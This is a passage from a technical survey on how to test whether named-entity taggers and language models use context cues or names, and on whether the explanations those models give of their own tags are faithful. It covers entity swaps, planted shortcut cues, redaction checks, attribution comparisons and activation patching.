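Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, changed contexts as well as names, using OntoNotes. They replaced each name with another from the same narrow class in Wikidata, so "Beijing" might become "Bari" because both are big cities. They made new person names by combining real first, middle and last names at random. To change a context, they masked up to three content words and had BERT fill the gaps with words it ranked between 100th and 200th, which tend to be grammatical but unexpected. These are the F1 scores for four of their six taggers:

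| Tagger | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers memorise patterns in names instead of reasoning from context. The two kinds of change are not comparable, though. They replaced 93% of the names but only about 10% of the words in the test set, and nothing ensured that the replaced words were cues. In "The CEO of Acme resigned on Monday", the edit might change only "resigned". (They did favour edits that hurt the BiLSTM-CRF, which makes the context changes somewhat harder than random ones.)

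The new names were also unusually difficult because, except for person names, Lin and colleagues kept only those that the taggers got wrong when the name stood alone. This selection exaggerates the drop in F1. Person names and unchanged names make up only a third of the test set, yet RoBERTa found 63.7% of all names, so the surrounding sentence must have helped it with many names that it could not tag in isolation. This is evidence that RoBERTa uses context, although the study is usually read as evidence that taggers don't.

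The two changes caused errors on largely different names, with an overlap of 4%. RoBERTa's recall fell by about 28 points with new names and 5 with new contexts, and two unrelated sets of errors of those sizes would also overlap by about 4%. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that some tags depend on the name and others on the context.

Recent evidence from language models is mixed, and it concerns question answering. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in source documents without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 54.5% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and from 74.5% to 73.2% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, though the second drop could easily be chance.

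### Changing the context and keeping the name

Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, put the same person names into 400 sentences to find which sentences best reveal that a name was in a tagger's training data. ChatGPT wrote 100 statements, 100 exclamations, 100 commands and 100 questions, each with a slot for a name. Half of the 3,302 names came from the CoNLL-2003 training data, and the other half came from Wikidata and do not occur in that training data.

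Researchers tested six public taggers, the base and large versions of ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, all fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003. For each sentence, they paired names from the training data with new names and counted how often the tagger gave the training name a higher probability of being a person. A tagger that treated both groups alike would score about 50%.

For ALBERT-base, the training name won 75.1% of the pairs in "Bravo, ___, what an impressive performance!" but only 58.7% in "Are you going to ___'s art gallery opening tonight?" This 16-point gap was the largest for any tagger, and the smallest, for RoBERTa-large, was under 3 points.

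The measure behind the 16 points records only which name in a pair got the higher probability, not how much higher it was, so 0.999 against 0.998 counts the same as 0.9 against 0.4. The tagger might have tagged all the names as persons in both sentences. The study therefore doesn't show how strongly context affects a tag.

It does show that the effect of a context depends on the name. If each sentence raised or lowered every name's probability by the same amount, no pair of names would change order and all 400 sentences would have the same score. The effect also depends on the tagger, since the question about the art gallery was the worst sentence for ALBERT-base and the best for BERT-base. Removing even the one word "give" from "Did ___ give you any advice on starting something new?" lowered BERT-base's score from 65.1% to 61.9%. So a cue's effect on one name in one tagger is a poor guide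 to its effect elsewhere.

With no sentence around the names, the training name still scored higher in 65% to 72% of the pairs, depending on the tagger. Memorisation may not explain all of this, because names in Reuters stories from 1996 may look more typical to these taggers than names sampled at random from Wikidata. Either way, swapping a name can change a tagger's confidence even without any context.

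### A two-by-two test for one cue

To test one cue, it helps to change the name and the cue separately and then together. Take the sentence "The CEO of Google made headlines on Monday" and the claim that "the CEO of" explains the organisation tag on "Google". The tester replaces "Google" with an unfamiliar company name, such as the invented "Tarvik", and replaces "The CEO of" with "A story about", which suits almost any type of entity. This gives four natural sentences. The table shows made-up organisation probabilities for four kinds of tagger:

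| What the tagger uses | "CEO of Google" | "story about Google" | "CEO of Tarvik" | "story about Tarvik" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only the cue | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Either one is enough | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| It needs both | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The claim about "Google" predicts a large fall from the first column of probabilities to the next. This is right for the tagger that uses only the cue and the one that needs both, but wrong for the tagger that uses only the name.

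The tagger for which either one is enough is the case most likely to mislead. Let $L(n,c)$ be the log-odds of the organisation tag for name $n$ and cue $c$. With $c_0$ as the original cue and $c_1$ as its replacement, the cue's effect on a name is

$$\Delta(n)=L(n,c_0)-L(n,c_1)$$

For this tagger, $\Delta$ is $3.89-2.94=0.95$ for "Google" and $2.44-(-0.85)=3.29$ for "Tarvik". The cue is the main reason for the tag on "Tarvik", but it makes only a modest difference for "Google", which would have a probability of 0.95 without it. As with masked names, testing the cue only on unfamiliar names would overstate its role in the original sentence.

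An entity-switched dataset covers only two of the four combinations of name and context, the original sentence and a new name in the old context. It can't distinguish a tagger that uses only the context cue from one for which either the name or the cue is enough, because both tag "the CEO of Tarvik" correctly.

The *RockNER* results, by contrast, cover all four combinations of original and changed names and contexts for a whole test set. Changing the context lowered RoBERTa's F1 by 5.2 points with the original names and 4.9 with the new ones. If names and cues could often substitute for each other, the drop should have been clearly larger with the unfamiliar names. Perhaps they seldom can, but the more likely reason is that most of the edited words were not cues.

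As in deletion tests, the tester should compare the effects of changing the cue and changing a control phrase, for example from "on Monday" to "last week". The test also needs several new names and replacement phrases, since "A story about" may itself favour some entity types.

### What can spoil a swap

A new name may be easier or harder to tag than the old one. If Google replaces an obscure company, the tag could stay the same whatever the context, and it would look as if the cue explained the prediction. Two precautions are to choose new names that get about the same tag probability as the original in a neutral sentence, and to report results for familiar and unfamiliar names separately.

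The swap may also change the correct type. Ghaddar and colleagues point out that in "James won the league", only the name indicates that a person won. If "Liverpool" replaces "James", the correct label becomes organisation. They ran an extreme version of this test by shuffling the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set across all types while keeping the old labels. BERT-large had an F1 of 25.5 on the shuffled set, and 38.6 after the training that had made it rely more on context. The improvement is meaningful, but the scores are low partly because no reader could recover some of the labels.

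A change in the correct type matters less in the two-by-two test, which compares a tagger's outputs with each other rather than with the right answers. A tester can therefore change the correct type on purpose. For example, "Lincoln" is both a car maker and a city, so a tagger that uses the cue should move from organisation towards location when "the CEO of Lincoln" becomes "the mayor of Lincoln". As with swapped triggers, a move towards the new cue's type is stronger evidence that the tagger uses the cue than a loss of confidence alone.

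Swaps can also create odd combinations, such as an Italian newspaper with a Hindi name. Agarwal and colleagues considered this, but their BiLSTM correctly tagged "Navneet Nedungadi" as a person after the word "German", so mismatched nationalities do not always cause an error.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to write the replacements. It masks the words that an explanation ranks highest, and the language model fills the gaps so that the classifier's label changes. An explanation scores better when fewer words have to be rewritten. The edited text is fluent, but the score also depends on the language model's skill at editing. Replacing "a story about" with "the mayor of" can change a tag even if the original phrase had no effect on that tag.

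### Planting a cue

With natural text, nobody knows in advance which words a model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, deal with this by training a model to use a cue that they planted. Their work is on text classification, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Copy some of the training texts, insert an artificial word that occurs nowhere else, and set each copy's label according to that word. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
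2. Train one model on this mixed data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts that all contain the artificial word. The model trained on mixed data should be right almost every time, and the other should do no better than chance.
4. Apply each explanation method to the model trained on mixed data and check whether it ranks the artificial word first.

The third step is essential, because planting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws the same distinction between the features that determine the label in the data and those that influence the model. Bastings and colleagues had clear evidence that their models used the planted cues, because the models were right on at least 99.7% of the planted texts, while models trained on the original data were right on 50%.

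They planted three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one word fixes the label. In another, that word counts only if a further artificial word is present. In the last, the order of two artificial words determines the label. If $k$ is the number of planted words in a text, the score of an explanation method is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

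where $D$ is the test set and $\text{top}_k(x)$ contains the $k$ words that the method ranks highest in text $x$. These are results for sentences from film reviews:

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
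| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT is the simplest, the length of the gradient vector at each word. Gradients shrink when a model is confident, but precision depends only on how the words are ranked, and the ranking stays the same if all the gradients shrink together. For the same reason, a perfect score does not mean that the method measures how much a cue matters. A length also has no sign, so for a tagger it would not separate evidence for an organisation from evidence against one.

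The details of a method matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking its length, lowers precision to between 0.41 and 0.45 on these sentences. The integrated gradients in the table use a mask as BERT's baseline, and using padding instead lowers precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14. LIME usually worked better on BERT when it filled gaps with the "unknown word" symbol than with a mask. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning never used masks. All the results come from single training runs, but most of these differences are too large for that to matter much.

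No study appears to have planted cues in NER data. The procedure would have to be changed so that the tagger could not choose the type from the name. A tester could put one artificial word before names labelled as organisations and another before the same names labelled as persons. Switching the two words should then switch the tag, which would confirm that the tagger uses them. If it does, a good explanation method should rank the planted word above every word of the name.

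The closest existing work uses names as the planted cues. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor's name to 54% with the name from the negative reviews. Scores from LIME and from the paper's own method, which traces the output of influential attention heads back to the input words, separated the planted name from a random one better than scores from integrated gradients did.

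### Known answers for language models

Retraining a large language model to plant a cue takes a lot of computation. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) instead create conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt to find out which one it used. They first ask the model a question without any context, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answers "Newport", they ask again with a passage that puts the headquarters in Ankara. The second answer shows whether the model used the passage ("Ankara") or its memory ("Newport"). In other versions, the passage is irrelevant, or two passages give different wrong answers.

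One study tested four explanation methods on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. One measure was how much a method's five highest scores for the context reduced the uncertainty about which source the model had used. With a single conflicting passage, removing one word at a time reduced this uncertainty by about 20%, a new method called MechLight by about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention weights by about 9% each. With two conflicting passages, MechLight reduced it the most, by 25%.

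MechLight finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one and uses that head's attention weights as word scores. It therefore explains why the model chose one answer over another, much as one might explain why a tagger chose organisation over location. The other methods explain only the answer given, so part of MechLight's advantage may come from explaining the contrast.

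Even the better methods left most of the uncertainty unresolved, and all four did worse on longer passages. When the prompt contained two long passages, word removal and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and both attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. For a tagger, a position bias like this could make a cue look important just because of where it appears.

These results also raise some doubt about deletion tests. For Qwen2.5-7B with one conflicting passage, attention weights scored highest of the four methods on comprehensiveness, a deletion test, on both datasets checked. Yet they were nearly useless for telling whether a model had used the passage.

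The same idea would work for NER without any retraining, because Ghaddar and colleagues have collected sentences that could be used for it, such as the one that places Obama in Fukui Prefecture. If a tagger labels "Obama" as a person in a neutral sentence but as a location in that one, the context must have caused the change. An explanation of the location tag should therefore give more weight to words like "located in" than to the name. This would test whether a method can distinguish the influence of the name from that of the context, although it would not show which context word mattered most.

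### Whether success with planted cues carries over to natural ones

A planted word is easy for an explanation method to find because it is unique, always predicts the label and has no synonyms. Natural cues often overlap. In "The CEO of Acme told shareholders", for example, both "CEO" and "shareholders" suggest that Acme is a company. A method that finds every planted word could still misjudge how much each of these cues contributed to the prediction.

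Good evidence supports this worry. In the LSTM, gradient times input found the single planted word every time, but its score dropped to 0.76 on the same film-review sentences when the cue needed a second word, and to 0.35 on full-length reviews. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicts they use have a similar limit, since each answer comes from one dominant source.

Natural evidence can also make the known answer less certain. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) planted cues for a model that produces its own explanations, and the explanations included the cues less often as training continued. This is probably because the model was also learning what the other words meant, and those words agree with the planted label about half the time. Precision can't show whether the explanations became less faithful or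 the model started to use the other words too.

Planted cues can be made more realistic by having them sometimes appear with the wrong label. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with an actor's name in 20% of cases, and the name still lowered accuracy by 4 points on reviews where it suggested the wrong label. For NER, the most useful addition would be to plant two words that are each sufficient for the tag. A method that removes one word at a time would miss both, but one that tests pairs should detect them.

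The objection is a reason to treat planted cues as a minimum standard. There is little reason to trust a method on "the CEO of" if it misses a planted word that completely determines the label. Even when a method finds the planted word, its explanation of a particular sentence containing "the CEO of" still needs to be tested on that sentence.

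## Explanations from language models that tag entities

A language model can tag a name and then generate an explanation of which words led to the tag, which a BERT tagger cannot do. These explanations are easy to produce and usually read well. But the model generates them as it does any other text, by predicting likely next words, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this gives it no special access to how it reached its answer. For example, a model is likely to cite "The CEO of" when explaining why it tagged a name as a company, whether or not the phrase affected the tag.

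### Reasons before and after the tag

Ashok and Lipton (2023), in *PromptNER*, gave a language model definitions of the entity types and a few worked examples, and asked it for reasons as well as tags. Each line of output has a candidate phrase, a decision on whether it is an entity, and a reason that ends with the type. Only one of the seven reasons in their worked example mentions a word outside the candidate phrase. That reason, for "U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology", is "as he attended this institute is likely a university". The others rely on the phrase alone, as when Ohio is a location "as it is a state". A model that imitates this example will probably justify most of its tags by the name rather than the context. With GPT-4, the method reached an F1 of 83.5 on CoNLL-2003 with a handful of examples, and Ashok and Lipton found that the examples and definitions mattered most.

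The order of the output matters, because a language model writes from left to right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes explanations that follow the answer from reasoning that precedes it. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the tag and $\varepsilon$ the explanation, the model's probability of writing both is

$$P(y\mid x)\,P(\varepsilon\mid x,y)\quad\text{or}\quad P(\varepsilon\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,\varepsilon)$$

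An explanation written after the tag can't have influenced it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. If the model writes the explanation first, the tag can depend on it, so asking for reasons may change the tag. PromptNER places the reason after the decision that a phrase is an entity but before the entity's type.

### What written reasoning adds to accuracy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained a model to reason at length before tagging. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, retagged the sentences of an existing dataset and wrote out its reasoning. Another language model rated the reasoning for logic, coherence and accuracy, and the training set included only examples that scored at least 9 out of 10. The resulting 8-billion-parameter tagger averaged an F1 of 72.4 on seven datasets, compared with 60.1 for GPT-4 given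 no examples.

Most of the improvement came from the new tags, as tests with a smaller version show:

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No NER training | 31.9 |
| Existing dataset with its original tags | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's tags, no reasoning | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's tags and reasoning | 63.0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 65.1 |

Reasoning added 2.4 points and the new tags added 20.3. The gain from reasoning suggests that writing something before the tags helps, but it doesn't show that the tags depend on the particular words the reasoning cites. The model also learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasons, which did not describe the model's own processing.

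Reinforcement learning did nothing to correct this. The reward for each output was

$$R=10\,R_{F1}+R_{\text{schema}}$$

where $R_{F1}$ measures agreement with the correct entities and $R_{\text{schema}}$ is 1 if the output has a valid format and permitted types. A true reason and an irrelevant one earn the same reward if the entities are the same.

Huang and colleagues print the model's full reasoning for the sentence "Attorney General John Ashcroft, for example, is a career politician". The reasoning identifies "Attorney General" as a title and John Ashcroft as the person who holds it, and excludes "career politician" because the list of types has no professions. These steps are sensible, but Ashcroft is a well-known politician, so the model could have tagged his name without using the title.

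Zhan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning would let people trace a label through the steps that led to it. That works only if the label depends on those steps. Lanham and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence in arithmetic by putting a false step into the reasoning and checking whether the answer followed it. For the Ashcroft sentence, an experimenter could stop the reasoning before it mentions an entity type, insert a claim that "Attorney General" is the name of a ship, and let the model continue. A change of tag would show that the tag depends on the written reasoning, but not that the title in the sentence had caused the model to write its original reason.

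### The redaction check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed a check that needs no access to a model's probabilities. If a model names the words it needs for an answer, it should be unable to answer without them. For the sentiment of a paragraph, the check has four steps:

1. The model classifies the paragraph as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
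2. It lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces the listed words with "REDACTED" in square brackets.
4. A fresh session gets the redacted paragraph with the question from step 1. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the paragraph.

The session has to be new because a model with the earlier request in its context might change its answer just to comply with that request. In other versions of the check, the model itself redacts the paragraph or edits it so that the answer should change.

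Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on two of the four tasks. These were judging whether one text follows from another and answering simple questions about where someone is. Its lists were not faithful on film reviews or questions about stories. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral did far better than any other model. The researchers concluded that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation, so people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general.

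The check sets no limit on the number of words, so a long list has a better chance of passing. It also drops every text the model classified wrongly, which conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that an explanation method should work on errors too. The request in step 2 is also about the paragraph, not the model. When Madsen and colleagues asked what "you" or "a human" would find important, the results for the largest Llama 2 model hardly changed. The model may have been reporting what any reader would find important, although a model that judges texts as people do would give the same result.

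Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed the advantage of long lists by letting the model name only one word as its explanation. They used Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is based on Llama 2, so this is a repeat on similar models. For 1,000 texts from a sentiment dataset, they also redacted each word in turn to find the most influential one. Redacting that word changed the smaller model's answer in 34% of the texts, while redacting the word the model had named changed it in only 12%. The one-word limit partly explains the low score, since most answers don't depend on a single word, but the model also missed most of the words that mattered.

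Training the models on the influential words raised the smaller one's score on new texts from 12% to 30% and the larger one's from 14% to 26%. Other types of explanation often improved too. Since the training examples came from redacting words, the models had in effect learned to predict the result of the check. This ability is useful if it also works for other kinds of change to the text.

Results from 2026 are more favourable, but they come from different tests. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to change their own prediction. Their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also agreed better with the words people had marked, so these models may have improved because they are better at predicting what would change any reader's mind.

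*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a model's explanations to other models, which then predicted its behaviour on related inputs. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about how a model decides. For NER, a researcher could tell a second model that the tagger cited "the CEO of" as the reason for its tag, then ask it to predict the tagger's output for the same name after "a story about". If the reason doesn't improve such predictions, it is of little use as an explanation.

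### The redaction check for named entities

No published test of the reasons that language models give for entity tags appears to exist, but the redaction check needs only a few changes. For "The CEO of Google resigned on Monday", it could run as follows:

1. The model tags the sentence, and the tester records the type of one particular occurrence of the name.
2. The model lists up to three words that led to this type. It may cite the name or answer "none", because a request for context words alone would produce a cue even when the model had relied on the name.
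3. The tester replaces every occurrence of the name with a neutral placeholder such as "Vorn". A fresh session gets this version, with the placeholder marked, and chooses its type or "unknown". If the answer is "unknown", the context was not sufficient and the check can't go further.
4. Another fresh session gets the sentence with the placeholder and with the cited words redacted. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer "unknown" or choose another type.
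5. The tester redacts an unrelated phrase of the same length instead, which should leave the type unchanged.
6. The tester repeats the last two steps with the original name.

The placeholder is essential, because a model that sees "Google" can always answer, so every context cue for a famous name would fail the check. But the placeholder also changes the question, as these made-up results illustrate:

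| Name in the sentence | Nothing redacted | "The CEO of" redacted | "resigned on Monday" redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vorn" | organisation | unknown | organisation |
| "Google" | organisation | organisation | organisation |

As with masked names in deletion tests, the first row doesn't show that the cue explains the tag on "Google". To test that, the tester should keep the original name and compare probabilities, if the model provides them. A bracketed output format makes this easier because the model copies the name and then writes its type, so the tester can read the probability of the type as it is written. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, this format also had the best average F1 on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, 91.9, while a format that required character positions scored 53.9. If a service doesn't provide probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times and count how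 often it gives each answer.

The tester should also redact the entire context once. If the model still answers "organisation", that is its default answer, and redacting a cue will rarely change it.

### Self-explanations compared with other methods

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, ran into exactly this problem. On e-SNLI, Mistral and Llama 2 gave nearly the same label to everything, and masking every word in the input did not change a single answer. No explanation could have passed such a test. They therefore fine-tuned the models first, then masked the words chosen by each method and counted how often the predicted label changed. These are some of the percentages, where MedicalBios is a task of identifying people's medical occupations from short biographies:

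| Words masked | e-SNLI, Mistral 7B | e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B | e-SNLI, Llama 3 8B | MedicalBios, Mistral 7B | MedicalBios, Llama 2 7B | MedicalBios, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| Highest gradient times input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 14.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 |

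In every column, masking the words chosen by gradient times input changed more answers than masking the words the model named. For two of the three models on e-SNLI, masking the words they named changed fewer answers than masking random words. Part of the gap may come from masking fewer of the models' words. The number of masked words was capped at the number people had marked, and the models sometimes listed fewer words than that or words that were not in the text. The result did not hold for Llama 3 on MedicalBios before fine-tuning, where the model already performed well. Masking the words it named changed 36.9% of its answers, compared with 28.8% for gradient times input.

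Attribution scores can be more faithful than self-explanations and still be unreliable. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, on a sentiment task. In their tests with a small neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect when a feature was changed.

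The most detailed comparison for newer models is *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B. Entity resolution is a different task from entity recognition. The model gets two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, and decides whether they describe the same thing. In the same response, it scores the importance of each field or word.

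Teofili and colleagues removed growing shares of the highest-scoring features and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1. A smaller area means that F1 fell faster, so the highest-scoring features were more important. For scores on whole fields, self-explanations averaged between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the model and prompt, while two methods based on how the model's answers change when the records are altered averaged between 0.03 and 0.09. Those methods have an advantage because the test also alters the records. F1 compares the model's answers with the correct ones, so the measure doesn't directly count how often the model's answers change.

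Their findings on consistency avoid both problems. If a model gives conflicting reasons for the same answer, those reasons can't all be faithful. Rankings of fields under different prompt styles had average correlations of only 0.29 to 0.66, and the correlation between a model's scores for fields and its scores for the words in them was close to zero.

The size of these effects may not carry over to NER. In entity resolution, the decisive evidence is often a product's model number, and the tester doesn't have to keep a name fixed while changing its context. The inconsistency is more likely to carry over, since it concerns how language models respond when asked for importance scores. A tester could easily check this by asking a model in several ways for the cue behind a tag.

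Self-explanations may be most useful for suggesting which cues to test. Teofili and colleagues also built a hybrid method, Ellmer, which collects the features that a model cites most often across three prompts and then tests mainly those by altering the records. It performed nearly as well as a full search while using one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens. An NER version would test a cited cue such as "the CEO of" before accepting it, but it could miss cues that the model never mentions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) looks for such omissions in question answering by changing the concepts in a question and comparing those that most affect the answer with those the explanation mentions.

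### Entity types in hidden states

Researchers can also look for the type inside the model, without asking for an explanation. As a language model reads a sentence, each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. To read entity types, researchers can take the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each name and train a small classifier, called a probe, on many labelled examples:

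$$P(\text{type}=a\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_a^\top h+b_a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(w_{a'}^\top h+b_{a'})}$$

If the probe is accurate on new names, the states contain information about the type, but this doesn't show where the information came from. The state at "Google" would probably indicate an organisation in "I walked past Google" as well as after "the CEO of". A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes the tag.

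Morand and colleagues, in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), recover a name from its hidden state by inserting that state into a new prompt, in place of a word's input vector, and having the model write the name. Intermediate layers work best. When the model writes the correct name, the state contains enough information about the name to determine the entity's type without context. Finding the type in that state is therefore not evidence that the model used a context cue.

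Most current language models process text from left to right, so cues that come after a name can't affect the model's internal state at that name. In "Vorn appointed a new CEO", the word "CEO" can't influence the state at "Vorn", although the model can still use it when it writes the tag afterwards. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) deals with this by giving the model the sentence twice and reading the state at the second mention, which can reflect the whole sentence.

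Showing that a hidden state affects a model's output requires changing that state. Activation patching does this by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another and recording how the output changes. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) applied this method to three small language models and 200 everyday objects. The models read a description of each object that did not contain its name. The states of the description's words were then copied into a prompt with an empty description. This raised the probability of the right name more than copying states from descriptions of other objects. Context alone can therefore produce states that help a model name something. However, the effect was weak when only one state was copied from halfway through the network, and copying all of them is close to pasting in the description itself. The study also tested common nouns rather than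 entity types.

The same method could test a context cue. A researcher could compare "The CEO of Vorn was in the news" with "The story of Vorn was in the news". If the model splits both sentences into the same number of tokens, the name and its position are identical, so any difference between the two states at "Vorn" must come from "CEO" and "story". The researcher copies the state at "Vorn" from the first sentence into the second and asks the model for the entity's type. If organisation becomes more likely, the cue affects the tag through that state. Copying the state at "Vorn" from "The tale of Vorn was in the news" instead serves as a control, since it should have little effect. If the first copy has no effect either, the cue may still matter, because the model can take information directly from "CEO" when it writes the type. Copying the state at "CEO" as well would test that route. Repeating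 the experiment with "Google" would show how much of the effect remains when the model knows the name.
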